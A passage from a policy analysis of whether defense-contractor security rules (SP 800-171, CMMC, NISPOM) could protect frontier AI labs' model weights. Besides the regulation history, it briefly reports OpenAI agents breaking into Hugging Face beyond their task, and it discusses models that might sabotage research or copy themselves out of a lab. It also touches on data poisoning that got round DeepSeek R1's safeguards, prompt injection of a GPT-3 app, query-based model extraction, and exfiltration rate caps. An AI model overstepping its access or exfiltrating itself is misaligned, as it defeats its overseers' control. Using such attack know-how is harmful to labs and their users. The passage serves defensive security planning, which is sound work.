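In February 2022, the FBI, the NSA and CISA warned that Russian state hackers had been targeting cleared defense contractors for at least two years. The hackers had taken sensitive but unclassified information, and in some cases had kept access to a company's network for six months or more. Their methods included guessing passwords, tricking employees into revealing them, and exploiting known flaws that firms hadn't fixed. That October, the agencies described another case, in which several groups of advanced hackers had probably been inside one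 defense organization's network, some of them for a long time. The agencies didn't name a country and couldn't determine how the first intruders had got in.

Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Defense Department, according to the inspector general's 2019 audit. The total includes stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as intrusions, and leaves out anything contractors didn't notice or report. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites 2025 reports by US intelligence agencies that foreign states were still targeting defense firms for sensitive information.

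### Cleared facilities

The Navy theft and the Russian campaign reached unclassified information, so they are evidence of how well the rules for CUI work but little evidence of how well the NISPOM protects classified systems. A theft from a contractor's classified network would be much less likely to become public.

DCSA's reviews rate how well a company runs its security program at each facility, on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. A company with a good rating could still have lost secrets without knowing it. DCSA's yearly figures include the number of reviews and of foreign attempts to obtain secrets that contractors noticed, but they don't show how many of those attempts succeeded.

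One case in the inspector general's 2019 audit involved classified information that had ended up on a contractor's internal network, in its webmail and in a commercial cloud. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Defense Department responsible for the contract, acted promptly, and the information stayed in the cloud and on the webmail server for almost two years. The inspector general told DCSA to assess the risk of leaving such material unprotected.

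This case shows how secrets can escape a strict regime without anyone breaking into a closed room, though a single case can't show how often that happens. The contractors that the Russian hackers targeted are another example, and all of them had facility clearances. DCSA's main job is to protect classified information. The department told it in May 2018 to oversee CUI on contractors' networks as well, but it hadn't begun to do so as of February 2019. If a lab kept its weights on its ordinary commercial systems, a facility clearance might protect them no better than it protected these contractors' unclassified files.

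### A weak standard or an unenforced one

The evidence suggests that intruders have breached contractors mostly because firms ignored the security requirements, which points to poor enforcement rather than a weak standard. Auditors kept finding weak passwords, logins without multi-factor authentication and unpatched flaws at contractors, and the Russian hackers exploited these same weaknesses. Firms that had fully met SP 800-171 would have been harder to breach in these ways, though a clever enough phishing message can defeat some kinds of multi-factor authentication.

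The rules also had weaknesses. For years, a contractor could comply with SP 800-171 by having a plan to implement a requirement instead of implementing it. The standard also calls for complex passwords without setting a minimum length. In 2019 the inspector general recommended requiring at least 15 characters and locking accounts after three failed login attempts. The department's deputy chief information officer replied that the government-wide rules on CUI didn't allow the department to require this. The inspector general disagreed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* listed one of the resulting recommendations as still open about six years later.

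The record is strong evidence against letting companies assess their own compliance. Few of the contractors in it are known to have met all 110 requirements, so it is only weak evidence against the requirements themselves, and it gives their supporters no examples of the requirements working.

No public study seems to have compared how often intruders got into firms that complied with how often they got into firms that didn't. The inspector general's audits examined firms' controls, and the Justice Department's cases concerned what firms had claimed about those controls.

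Counting reported breaches wouldn't show whether compliance keeps contractors secure, because SP 800-171 also requires firms to monitor their networks, and firms that do so detect more of their intruders. Suppose that, in a year, hackers enter 50 out of 1,000 compliant firms and 100 out of 1,000 others. If the compliant firms notice 80 percent of the break-ins and the others notice 30 percent, the compliant firms will report 40 and the others only 30. The rules would look harmful even though they had cut break-ins by half. State hackers also probably put the most effort into firms with the most valuable secrets, which may be the same firms that spend the most on security.

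A better study would have government assessors score a random sample of contractors. Investigators would then search every network for intruders in the same way, whether or not the firm had reported a break-in. They would compare firms of similar size that held similar information, and determine whether the hackers in each break-in had exploited a failure to meet the standard. If hackers often got into firms that met the standard, it would be too weak.

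The Defense Department already has some of the data it would need to judge whether compliance keeps contractors secure, including DIBCAC's assessments and contractors' incident reports. In 2021 GAO recommended that the department develop measures of CMMC's outcomes, and GAO has since recorded the recommendation as implemented. CMMC's outside certifications would have added independent assessments of many more firms. Since the suspension in July 2026, the department has had to rely mainly on scores that firms give themselves. Those scores can be wrong, as MORSECORP's was by 246 points.

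## Why CMMC was delayed, and whether the same would happen with labs

The Defense Department created CMMC because it couldn't trust the scores contractors gave themselves, and seven years after announcing the program it still relies on those scores. Anyone who proposes a similar program for labs has to explain why it would go faster. Some of the delay comes from the huge number of small firms in the defense industry, a problem that wouldn't arise with frontier labs. Some comes from how the government writes rules and responds to complaints about them.

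### Seven years of postponements

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to develop a cybersecurity framework for contractors by February 1, 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024). The department had announced CMMC in 2019 and released version 1.0 in January 2020, according to CSIAC's *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*. This version had five levels and relied on third-party certification. The department planned to include it in all contracts by 2026.

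Small firms soon objected. FedScoop's *CMMC uncertainty threatens small contractors, business leaders warn* describes a June 2021 House hearing where business owners said nobody could tell them what certification would cost or when they would need it. One complained that the department was communicating largely through LinkedIn. The subcommittee's chairman called the measures "overly harsh". In a survey published that week by IPC, an electronics trade group, 24 percent of respondents expected the cost and burden to push them out of defense work.

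Five months later, the department announced CMMC 2.0, which cut the five levels to three and let more firms assess themselves. The department then needed two regulations, one to set up the program and one to put it into contracts. It proposed the program rule in December 2023, more than two years after announcing version 2.0, and finished it in October 2024. It proposed the contract rule in August 2024 and received comments from 97 respondents, according to Federal Register (2025). While the department was working on the final text, the Trump administration began requiring agencies to eliminate ten rules for each new one. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quoted Stacy Bostjanick, a department official, as having "a hope and a prayer" of getting CMMC into contracts by the middle of 2025. The contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025.

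The department planned to introduce the program in four phases. Phase 1 required only self-assessments. Phase 2 would add third-party certification a year later, and Level 3 would follow in 2027. By November 2028, every applicable contract would include CMMC. The department suspended the plan on July 13, 2026, four months before Phase 2 was due to begin.

### The suspension and the task force

The suspension stopped the later phases "until further notice" but left contractors' underlying security duties in force. Contracting officers could remove the requirement for outside assessments from an existing contract at the next routine modification, but they had to remove it before extending the contract.

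The department then gave a new task force 60 days to review the program. Its members came from the Small Business Administration, the White House and several parts of the department. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wouldn't name them but promised to publish their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

The task force asked industry for comments and got more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that, according to Davies, more than half of the respondents supported the suspension. This is weaker support than it sounds because the firms that suffered most from the program had the most reason to respond. Five of the seven questions were also about cost and paperwork, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026*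 (2026), a chronology from a company that sells compliance software.

On September 3, about a week before the 60 days were up, an acquisition memo again directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessments and keep self-assessments. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

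Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on November 18 that the task force agreed with small firms that clearer marking of CUI would do the most to reduce the number of companies that face these costs. Lattie had a stake in that conclusion, but he also told the subcommittee not to lower the standard, because "the threat is real".

Phase 2 was still on hold at the time of the hearing. A week earlier, the House had unanimously passed a bill to give small firms information about complying with CMMC or "a successor program", according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Small Business Cybersecurity, Foreign Threats Bills*. The bill would therefore still apply if the department replaced CMMC.

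### What certification costs a small firm

Davies blamed the cost of compliance, a severe shortage of assessors, and "complex regulatory timelines" for driving small firms away (MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*). The department relied on cost figures from the Small Business Administration (SBA 2026). Other estimates are lower, partly because they cover different things. PreVeil, which sells software for CMMC compliance, priced the assessment separately from the preparation for it.

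| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| SBA | Everything, with a third-party assessment | Up to about $593,800 |
| SBA | Everything, with a self-assessment | About $388,600 |
| Lattie | Preparation, outside assessor and repairs for his five-person company | Just under $200,000 |
| PreVeil | The assessment alone | $30,000 to $50,000 |

According to SBA's figures, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much as one that hires an assessor, so suspending outside assessments leaves most of the cost in place. Much of that remaining cost presumably comes from meeting SP 800-171, which contractors have had to follow since the end of 2017. A firm that was already following it would have had much less left to pay for. Some of the complaints about CMMC are therefore about an older rule that the department had rarely enforced. This doesn't apply to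 a firm seeking its first defense contract, which would have to pay the full cost before earning anything from the contract.

Contractors can include compliance costs in the rates they charge the government. Bostjanick expected them to do this and said the department was preparing its program managers for higher prices. But a small firm has to find the money up front and may not win the contract.

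A Senate defense bill, which was stalled in July, proposed $50 million in grants of up to $100,000 each toward assessments. That would pay for 500 full grants.

### Too few assessors

In March 2026, GAO warned of a possible shortage of assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but the Cyber AB had authorized only 92 assessment firms by December 2025 (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). SBA's count was higher, at more than 120,000 affected small businesses, perhaps because it included some that could assess themselves. GAO found that the department hadn't systematically planned for problems outside its control, such as private companies supplying too few assessors.

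By the end of March, 103 firms were authorized to conduct assessments, and 1,074 of the 80,000 contractors that needed Level 2 certificates had them, a little over 1 percent. Certificates last three years, so covering all 80,000 contractors would require about 26,700 assessments a year, or five a week for each firm. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands of assessors.

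The shortage of assessors wouldn't have arrived all at once in November. The Cyber AB had explained at a public meeting in June that November 10 was when new contracts could start requiring certification. It wasn't a deadline for every contractor, so demand would have grown over the following years, and the number of assessors might have grown with it. But a company has little reason to hire and train assessors for a requirement that the government keeps postponing, so the delays probably made the shortage worse.

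### Careless marking

Contractors must protect CUI, but the government often doesn't tell them clearly which information is CUI. SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, said small firms raised this concern most often. Several trade groups told the task force that officials and large contractors respond to the uncertainty by imposing CMMC on every subcontractor, including some that will never see CUI.

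Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machine shop in Georgia, described the effect at the November hearing. Her company sends parts out for specialized work such as heat treatment, and the subcontractor needs the engineering drawing to do it. People often tell her to share only the necessary information, but she can't cut up a drawing without losing details the subcontractor needs. If the drawing is marked as CUI and the subcontractor can't meet the requirements, she may have nobody to do the work. She wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government whether something was really CUI and get an answer by a fixed date. Other witnesses suggested secure online workspaces where small suppliers could view the drawings without building their own protected systems, though Giddens said machinists would still need some printed copies.

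Officials over-mark because they don't pay to protect the harmless drawings they mark, but may get into trouble for leaving a sensitive one unmarked. Stricter assessments make each unnecessary mark more expensive without giving officials any reason to be more careful.

### The program's defenders

The Cyber AB told the task force that a program run by private assessors in a competitive market was "the converse of bureaucracy", though it supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. Its defense is unsurprising, since it exists to run this system. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had less at stake. Its comment on the draft program rule called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors do what their contracts require. The Professional Services Council, a trade group, complained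 about CUI marking but wanted the department to carry out the program better rather than postpone it.

PreVeil proposed a compromise in which larger firms would continue with outside assessments and small firms would assess themselves, but would have to produce evidence and face real penalties for false claims. It called self-assessment without consequences "proven ineffective". Universities that do defense research asked for more flexible requirements and more help from the department's compliance experts (Cummings 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

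MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78 percent of the contractors surveyed were still working toward certification or already had it, while 22 percent had delayed or slowed their efforts. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, and firms that had given up on CMMC may have been less likely to answer it.

Large contractors help explain this persistence. In April, L3Harris's missile business asked its suppliers for proof of certification by July 30 where the government contract required it. After the suspension, Elbit's American subsidiary told suppliers to keep going and to check with their buyers before canceling an assessment. Only 23 percent of the large contractors in Redspin's survey said they were relaxing their requirements, although another 40 percent hadn't decided. Large contractors have their own reasons to care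 about the security of the suppliers they depend on, whatever the government currently requires.

A lab has no larger contractor above it to play this role. Its biggest customers might ask about security, but they care mainly about their own data and lose little if a foreign state copies the model they use.

### A few labs instead of 80,000 contractors

Cost would be a much smaller problem for labs. SBA's highest figure is less than 1 percent of GPT-4's reported training cost. A lab would pay far more than a machine shop because its systems are much larger, but even 100 times SBA's figure would be less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. A lab would probably object more to the engineers' time and the delay than to the money.

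The assessor shortage is also avoidable. If the government assessed ten labs once a year, with a team of 15 people spending eight weeks at each, it would need 1,200 person-weeks of work, or about 27 full-time assessors working 45 weeks a year. This would be a small addition to the staff DCSA already has for reviewing cleared facilities, and using government staff would avoid the weaknesses the inspector general found in the authorization of private assessors.

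These assessors would be hard to find, though. They would have to understand training clusters well enough to question the engineers who built them, and labs pay such people much more than the government does. With only a few labs to assess, the assessors would also get to know the staff well, and some would hope to work at the labs later.

The number of firms covered could also grow, as it did in the defense industry, if each lab had to impose the rules on its suppliers. But most of a lab's suppliers can work without a copy of the weights, whereas Giddens's subcontractor can't treat a part without the drawing. For example, an outside tester can query a model while the weights stay on the lab's own machines. Cloud providers are the main exception. If ten labs each had 50 suppliers that needed certificates, the total would be 500, and private assessors had already certified twice that many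 contractors by March 2026.

A rule that covered smaller AI developers would bring back some of the cost problem. A threshold based on computing power could prevent this at first, but more firms would cross it as computing became cheaper. The government would then have to keep raising the threshold or cover more firms.

### What could go wrong again

Unclear scope is a real risk for labs, even though "model weights" sounds more precise than "controlled unclassified information". A lab has many versions of each model, including copies saved during training, compressed versions that need less computing power, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and smaller models trained on the original's answers. A rule would have to say which of these count. It would also have to say when an old model no longer needs protection, or labs would go on guarding models no better than ones anyone could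 download for free. Officials making these decisions would have the same reasons to mark too much as they do with drawings, while a lab making them would have reasons to mark too little.

The scope would be even harder to define if the rule covered research ideas. Nobody can list everything useful that a lab's researchers know, and a lab that tried to protect every document mentioning any of it would protect too much, like a contractor with a cabinet full of over-marked drawings.

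The government could also take as long to write the rules. CMMC was slow even though Congress had set a deadline for its framework, and Section 1513, which covers securing the department's AI systems, has no deadline. The department announced CMMC 2.0 in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. If rules for labs took as long, they would apply to a very different industry from the one their writers had studied.

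The department can move quickly. In September 2020, it issued an interim rule on assessing contractors, which took effect two months later. An interim rule is binding before the agency responds to public comments, which saves time but increases the risk of mistakes. Congress could also write the main duties into a statute, as the first approach in Mitch and colleagues' comparison would allow, and leave only the technical details to an agency.

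Those details can become outdated, as CMMC shows. NIST published Revision 3 of its standard in May 2024, five months before the Defense Department finished a program rule that still required Revision 2. Because the rule names the revision, the department needs another rule to change it. It listed one for July 2026 but hadn't published it by early September. A rule proposed in June for contractors across the government would use Revision 3, so a company that works for both the Defense Department and a civilian agency might have to follow both versions.

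A new generation of chips that protect weights better, or a new method of attack, could appear between two revisions of the rules for labs. Congress could let an agency update the technical requirements by notice, without writing a new rule each time. Labs would then have less chance to point out mistakes, and might reasonably want time to object.

Industry complaints led the department to loosen CMMC in 2021, and similar complaints led it to suspend the program in 2026. Labs couldn't credibly say that an assessment would bankrupt them, and no federal agency has the job of representing them as SBA represents small firms. But they could argue that security would slow them down in a race with China. The department cited "speed to capability" as one reason for suspending CMMC, and Section 1513 requires it to consider the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A few labs on which the government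 depends may also have more influence than thousands of machine shops, particularly when the labs' chief executives can complain directly to the president.

Every postponement also encourages firms to wait. Davies said that the money contractors had already spent on compliance was not "spent in vain", and it presumably did make them more secure. But a competitor that did nothing saved that money and, for now, can win the same contracts by assessing itself. A lab that expected the government to back down would have a good reason not to prepare, especially if preparing meant falling behind.

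### Three-year certificates

A three-year certificate may suit a machine shop that keeps the same servers for most of that time. A lab that released a new model every four months would release nine before its certificate expired. It might also rebuild its training cluster more than once, after which the systems the assessors examined would no longer exist.

CMMC partly allows for changing systems by requiring a new assessment after a significant change. Contractors were unsure what counted as significant, and in the spring of 2026 the Defense Department added the question to its official guidance. A broad definition could keep a lab under assessment almost permanently, while a narrow one would leave it with a certificate for its old systems. Labs would need their own definition. For example, adding more of the same chips to a cluster might not count, while connecting the cluster to a new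 network would.

Davies wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to depend less on assessments of a firm at a single point in time. For labs, that could mean assessing how a lab approves changes as well as the systems it has on the day of the assessment. Labs could also automatically report a few important facts, such as how many accounts can read the weights and how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Government testers could return without warning between full assessments.

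The government made a similar change when it adopted continuous vetting for cleared staff, and it is still waiting for the new computer system. A regulator for labs could start with frequent visits, which require no new software, and add automatic reports as they became ready.

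## Whether the required controls stop the theft of model weights

Frequent inspections would protect a lab only if the inspectors checked for the right things. Some of the contractor controls would work unchanged for model weights, but the rules don't cover several ways of stealing or damaging a model that have no equivalent for a technical drawing.

### Controls and threats compared

The table shows which controls in each set of rules address each of six threats. An entry means that the rules include a relevant requirement, not that the requirement would stop a capable attacker. The last column combines RAND's proposals for SL3 to SL5, the security levels meant to resist attackers ranging from crime syndicates to the most capable states.

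| Threat | SP 800-171 | CMMC Level 3 additions | NISPOM rules for classified systems | What RAND adds at SL3 to SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Multi-factor login, fixes for known flaws, monitoring of network boundaries | Round-the-clock monitoring, searches for hidden intruders, yearly penetration tests | Government authorization of each system, separation from public networks | Hardware limits on outgoing data and, at SL5, a completely isolated network |
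| Misuse of legitimate access | Minimum necessary permissions, logs that identify the user | Protection of systems when adverse information about a person emerges | Personnel clearances, monitoring of users, an insider threat program | Interfaces that stop even trusted staff from copying the weights |
| Compromised hardware or suppliers | Very little in Revision 2 | A supply chain risk plan, cryptographic checks on essential software | Limits on foreign ownership, clearances for subcontractors with classified work | Reviewed hardware sources, suppliers as secure as the lab |
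| Physical entry | Locks, visitor escorts, entry logs | Nothing specific | Government-approved storage for classified material | Guards and checks that stop one or two people from getting in alone |
| Copying a model's behavior through its public interface | Nothing | Nothing specific | Not applicable, because the public has no access | Blocking of suspicious queries, limits on each account |
| Tampering with training | Malware scans and control of system changes, but no checks on training data | Cryptographic checks on essential software | Review of changes that affect security, but no checks on training data | Comparison of security software with a trusted copy |

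SP 800-171 helps most against remote intrusion, and Level 3 strengthens that protection. The Level 3 text in eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires machines to prove their identity to each other cryptographically, where possible, before they connect. It also requires automated tools that find unauthorized or misconfigured components, which the firm must then remove or quarantine. These controls would be valuable in a training cluster, where one unauthorized machine among thousands would probably go unnoticed. Level 3 also covers specialized equipment such as industrial control systems, which a firm must either protect to the same standard or put on a separate network. An AI data center has a lot of this equipment because it needs so much power and cooling.

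### Secrecy and tampering

NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep information confidential, but someone who wants to tamper with a model's training may not need to read anything secret. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and in 2025 users could exploit the text to get around the model's safeguards. The researcher didn't have to break into DeepSeek, so he could have done this even if the company had a perfect score on SP 800-171.

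Level 3's cryptographic checks on software would help a little. If a lab applied the same kind of check to its finished weights, it could show that nobody had altered the file since training, but not that the training was sound. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned data changes what the model learns and leaves no obvious trace in the result. An attacker could also make the bad behavior depend on two conditions, such as an American software project and a particular company's name, so that the lab's own tests would be unlikely to trigger it.

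Thiergart and colleagues would make labs hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing anything flagged. They admit that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so even a standard written for AI doesn't fully solve the problem yet. RAND's 2024 report covers tampering with models only as a step toward theft, but some of its measures would still help against tampering in general. At SL4, for example, a change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for approval, which gives several people time to notice a malicious change.

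### Small enclaves and large clusters

A contractor can keep its CUI in an enclave, a small group of protected computers, but a lab can't do the same with its weights. Every group of chips that runs the model needs a copy in memory, and a popular model may run on thousands of chips in several data centers, some of them owned by a cloud company. An enclave that included all those chips would cover most of the lab's operations.

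The lab also couldn't certify a few servers at Level 2 and then claim Level 3 for everything else. The perfect Level 2 score has to cover the same systems as the Level 3 certification, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

Encryption helps a lab less than it helps a contractor. A contractor's drawing can stay encrypted until someone opens it, but chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and a commercial model runs all the time. RAND cited a flaw, disclosed in January 2024, that let one program read private data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. SP 800-171 doesn't require confidential computing, which is meant to protect weights while they're in use. IFP reported in 2025 that the latest Nvidia chips offered it for a whole rack of servers, but that it wasn't yet robust enough for an entire cluster.

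Another problem is forgotten copies, such as a temporary copy that a researcher makes and nobody deletes. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access link granted more permission than intended. SP 800-171 would require a lab to protect every copy but wouldn't limit the number of copies. For SL3, RAND recommended keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places and allowing no more than 20 people to copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy.

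Limits on access to the weights would disrupt research. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives the user full access to the weights. A lab would have to rewrite these tools or move the people who use them onto an isolated network.

### Isolation and customers

NIST's larger catalog of controls, SP 800-53, includes a requirement to separate public systems from internal networks, either physically or logically. Thiergart and colleagues mark the choice between the two "not applicable" in their SL5 draft because their network has no public systems. A lab can keep a model it uses only for research on such a network, but not a model it sells.

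RAND's SL4 is a compromise that allows the machines holding the weights to have outside connections, but only through simple, specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code and passes little more than requests and answers. Customers could still use the model, and an intruder would have far fewer ways to steal the weights.

A thief who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copycat model on them. RAND's experts disagreed about whether someone could also work out the weights from the answers, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". By early 2024, researchers had recovered one component of several OpenAI models using access that any customer can buy. The contractor rules don't address this kind of theft because the thief is an authorized customer using the system as intended.

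RAND wanted labs to look for suspicious patterns across all their customers, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and to suspend accounts in severe cases. It also wanted labs to limit how fast each account could query a model, but it considered this less reliable than most of the other defenses it listed. A patient attacker who asks ordinary-looking questions may be very hard to distinguish from a business that uses the model heavily.

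Isolating a network doesn't fully protect it. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, found unintended communication about 300 times a year. RAND also cited a security company that had identified 17 families of malicious software built to reach isolated networks through USB devices, and that suspected states were behind all of them. A lab would therefore need to monitor its network even if it were isolated.

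### A cap on outgoing data

SP 800-171 requires a firm to monitor and control communications at the boundaries of its network, but it sets no limit on how much data may leave. A lab could choose to set one and describe it in its security plan. An assessor couldn't fail a lab for having no limit, even if a thief could copy out its weights in an afternoon.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it out of the network takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

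A thief may not need the whole file. RAND pointed out that models still work decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advised labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take the whole file | Rounded to 4 bits | A tenth of the file | Text the connection can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
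| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes | 31 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 5 percent of the file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years | 400 tokens a second |

The bottom row is the limit RAND gave as an example for SL4, and it applies to all of a protected system's connections combined. The last column assumes four bytes per token.

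A cap of 1 megabit a second on outbound data would let a thief who needs only a tenth of the weight file finish in nine days. That cap is too loose to rely on, because Russian hackers stayed inside some defense contractors' networks for six months or more. A cap of 400 tokens a second would hold the thief to about 5 percent of the file a year, and the model would probably be obsolete before the thief had enough of it. But the lab could then serve only 16 customers at once, at 25 tokens a second each.

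A lab could treat each server as a separate protected system with its own cap, as RAND permits. But it would need about 63,000 servers to serve a million customers reading at once, and a thief could steal through several of them at the same time. Compressing the text would reduce the number of servers several times over, but not enough to make such a strict cap practical for a model the lab sells. For that model, the lab would have to accept a looser cap and rely more on detecting theft. The strict cap suits a model that a lab keeps for its own research. RAND said the right threshold needed more research.

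Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use less of the allowance, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the protected machines. They acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. A cap also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a storage device, and it doesn't protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of those ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen.

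### AI agents with employees' access

Labs increasingly give work to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. An agent that helps with research may be able to read and change the lab's code and start experiments on the cluster. SP 800-171 limits access to authorized users, processes acting on behalf of those users, and devices. An agent presumably counts as a process acting on behalf of the employee who started it.

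This works well for a backup program that does the same thing every night. But an agent chooses how to carry out its task, and it may do something the employee never asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Several of the required controls depend on the user being a person. Vetting is the clearest example, since an AI agent has no debts, relatives or criminal record to investigate, and clearing the employee who started it reveals nothing about how it will behave. Multi-factor login confirms that the right employee logged in, but the agent may then work under that login for hours. If the system logs everything under the employee's name, investigators may not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent copied a file. A rule that two people must approve a change is also weaker if both ask the same model whether the change is safe.

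An outsider might take control of an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. RAND described an early case from 2023, in which someone typed requests into a math application built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and got it to run code that gave him access to its internal settings. The application could do much less than a research agent at a lab.

Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct kind of insider threat. They think defenses against states would cover much of the danger, but their draft has no measures specifically for it yet. Parts of the design would restrict agents anyway. Experiments written by a model run in a confined environment with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so an agent couldn't either. Banerjee and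 Aarne recommend "AI control", which means monitoring a model as it works and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that nobody can be certain the model is trustworthy.

Rules for labs could adapt the existing controls by requiring a separate account for each AI agent, which would expire after a set time and have fewer permissions than the employee it works for. Only a person should be able to approve copying the weights. A cap on outgoing data needs no adapting because the hardware limits the flow whether a person or an agent is sending the data. This is a good reason to prefer limits on what an account can do over checks on who is using it, at least where agents do much of the work.

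### What transfers, and how to test the rest

Labs could adopt four of the contractor controls almost as they are:

- Access limits reduce the number of people and agents through whom a thief can reach the weights.
- Logging lets investigators work out what happened, provided an intruder can't erase the record. RAND wanted logs that people can add to but not edit.
- Multi-factor login stops an intruder who has only a password. From SL2 up, RAND asked for physical security keys, while SP 800-171 lets the firm choose the method.
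- Incident reporting within 72 hours would come far too late to stop a theft over a fast connection, but it could help the government warn other labs.

An outside team would have to test whether the remaining controls are enough to protect weights. The Level 3 text in the eCFR calls for a yearly penetration test using scanning tools and subject matter experts, but it doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be or how much access they get. RAND set much tougher terms at SL3, calling for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login, so that it could imitate an insider as well as an outsider. The team would separately test each of the lab's two independent layers of defense, and the lab would fail if either layer failed.

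Government teams could do this work, as in the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues described. Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agency teams test the labs' infrastructure while private security companies try to poison the labs' models.

A good trial would start with a lab that fully met SP 800-171 and the Level 3 additions. The lab would store a terabyte of random numbers on the same kind of servers as its real weights, with the same protection. Testers would start with an ordinary employee's account and, in a separate attempt, an AI agent's. They would have 90 days to get a tenth of the file out before security staff stopped them. The lab would then add a data cap and the restricted interfaces, and a new team of similar skill would try again. Meanwhile, other testers would slip harmless marked documents into the outside data the lab collects for training, to see whether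 its screening caught them.

If the testers got the file past the contractor controls but not past the added measures, the contractor rules would be too weak to protect weights, and a regulator would know what to add. If they failed both times, the added measures might not be worth their cost against attackers as skilled as the testers, although a state's attackers might be more capable. If they succeeded both times, the lab would have good reason to keep its most dangerous models off any machine with an outside connection.

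## Whether vetting catches insiders

However tightly a lab limits copying, it still has to trust some employees, and vetting is supposed to help it choose them. Two recent cases at AI companies and a much longer history of spies in government give some idea of how well vetting works.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages contained trade secrets about the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, but they didn't include a model's weights.

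Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China promoting his startup. In November 2023, he pitched the startup on stage in Beijing (The Wire China (2026)).

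In January 2026, a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that the trade secret convictions stood. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

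A background investigation in 2019 would probably not have predicted Ding's theft. As a foreign citizen, he normally couldn't have held a clearance, but apart from his nationality, investigators would have found an engineer who had come to the United States for a master's degree in 2010 and worked for several technology companies. Nothing in the public record suggests that he was already planning the theft, which he began three years later.

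Continuous vetting might have flagged Ding's trip to China in late 2022, but many Chinese engineers visit China. It was more suspicious that Google's badge records falsely showed him in the office while he was abroad. Anyone who compared them with government travel records would have known that something was wrong, but by then he had probably finished most of the uploads.

Google had better evidence on its own network. According to the original indictment, it searched Ding's past activity and found the uploads only after it learned of his presentation in Beijing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for about a year. A trained spy would presumably have been harder to find and wouldn't have promoted the results to investors.

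### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

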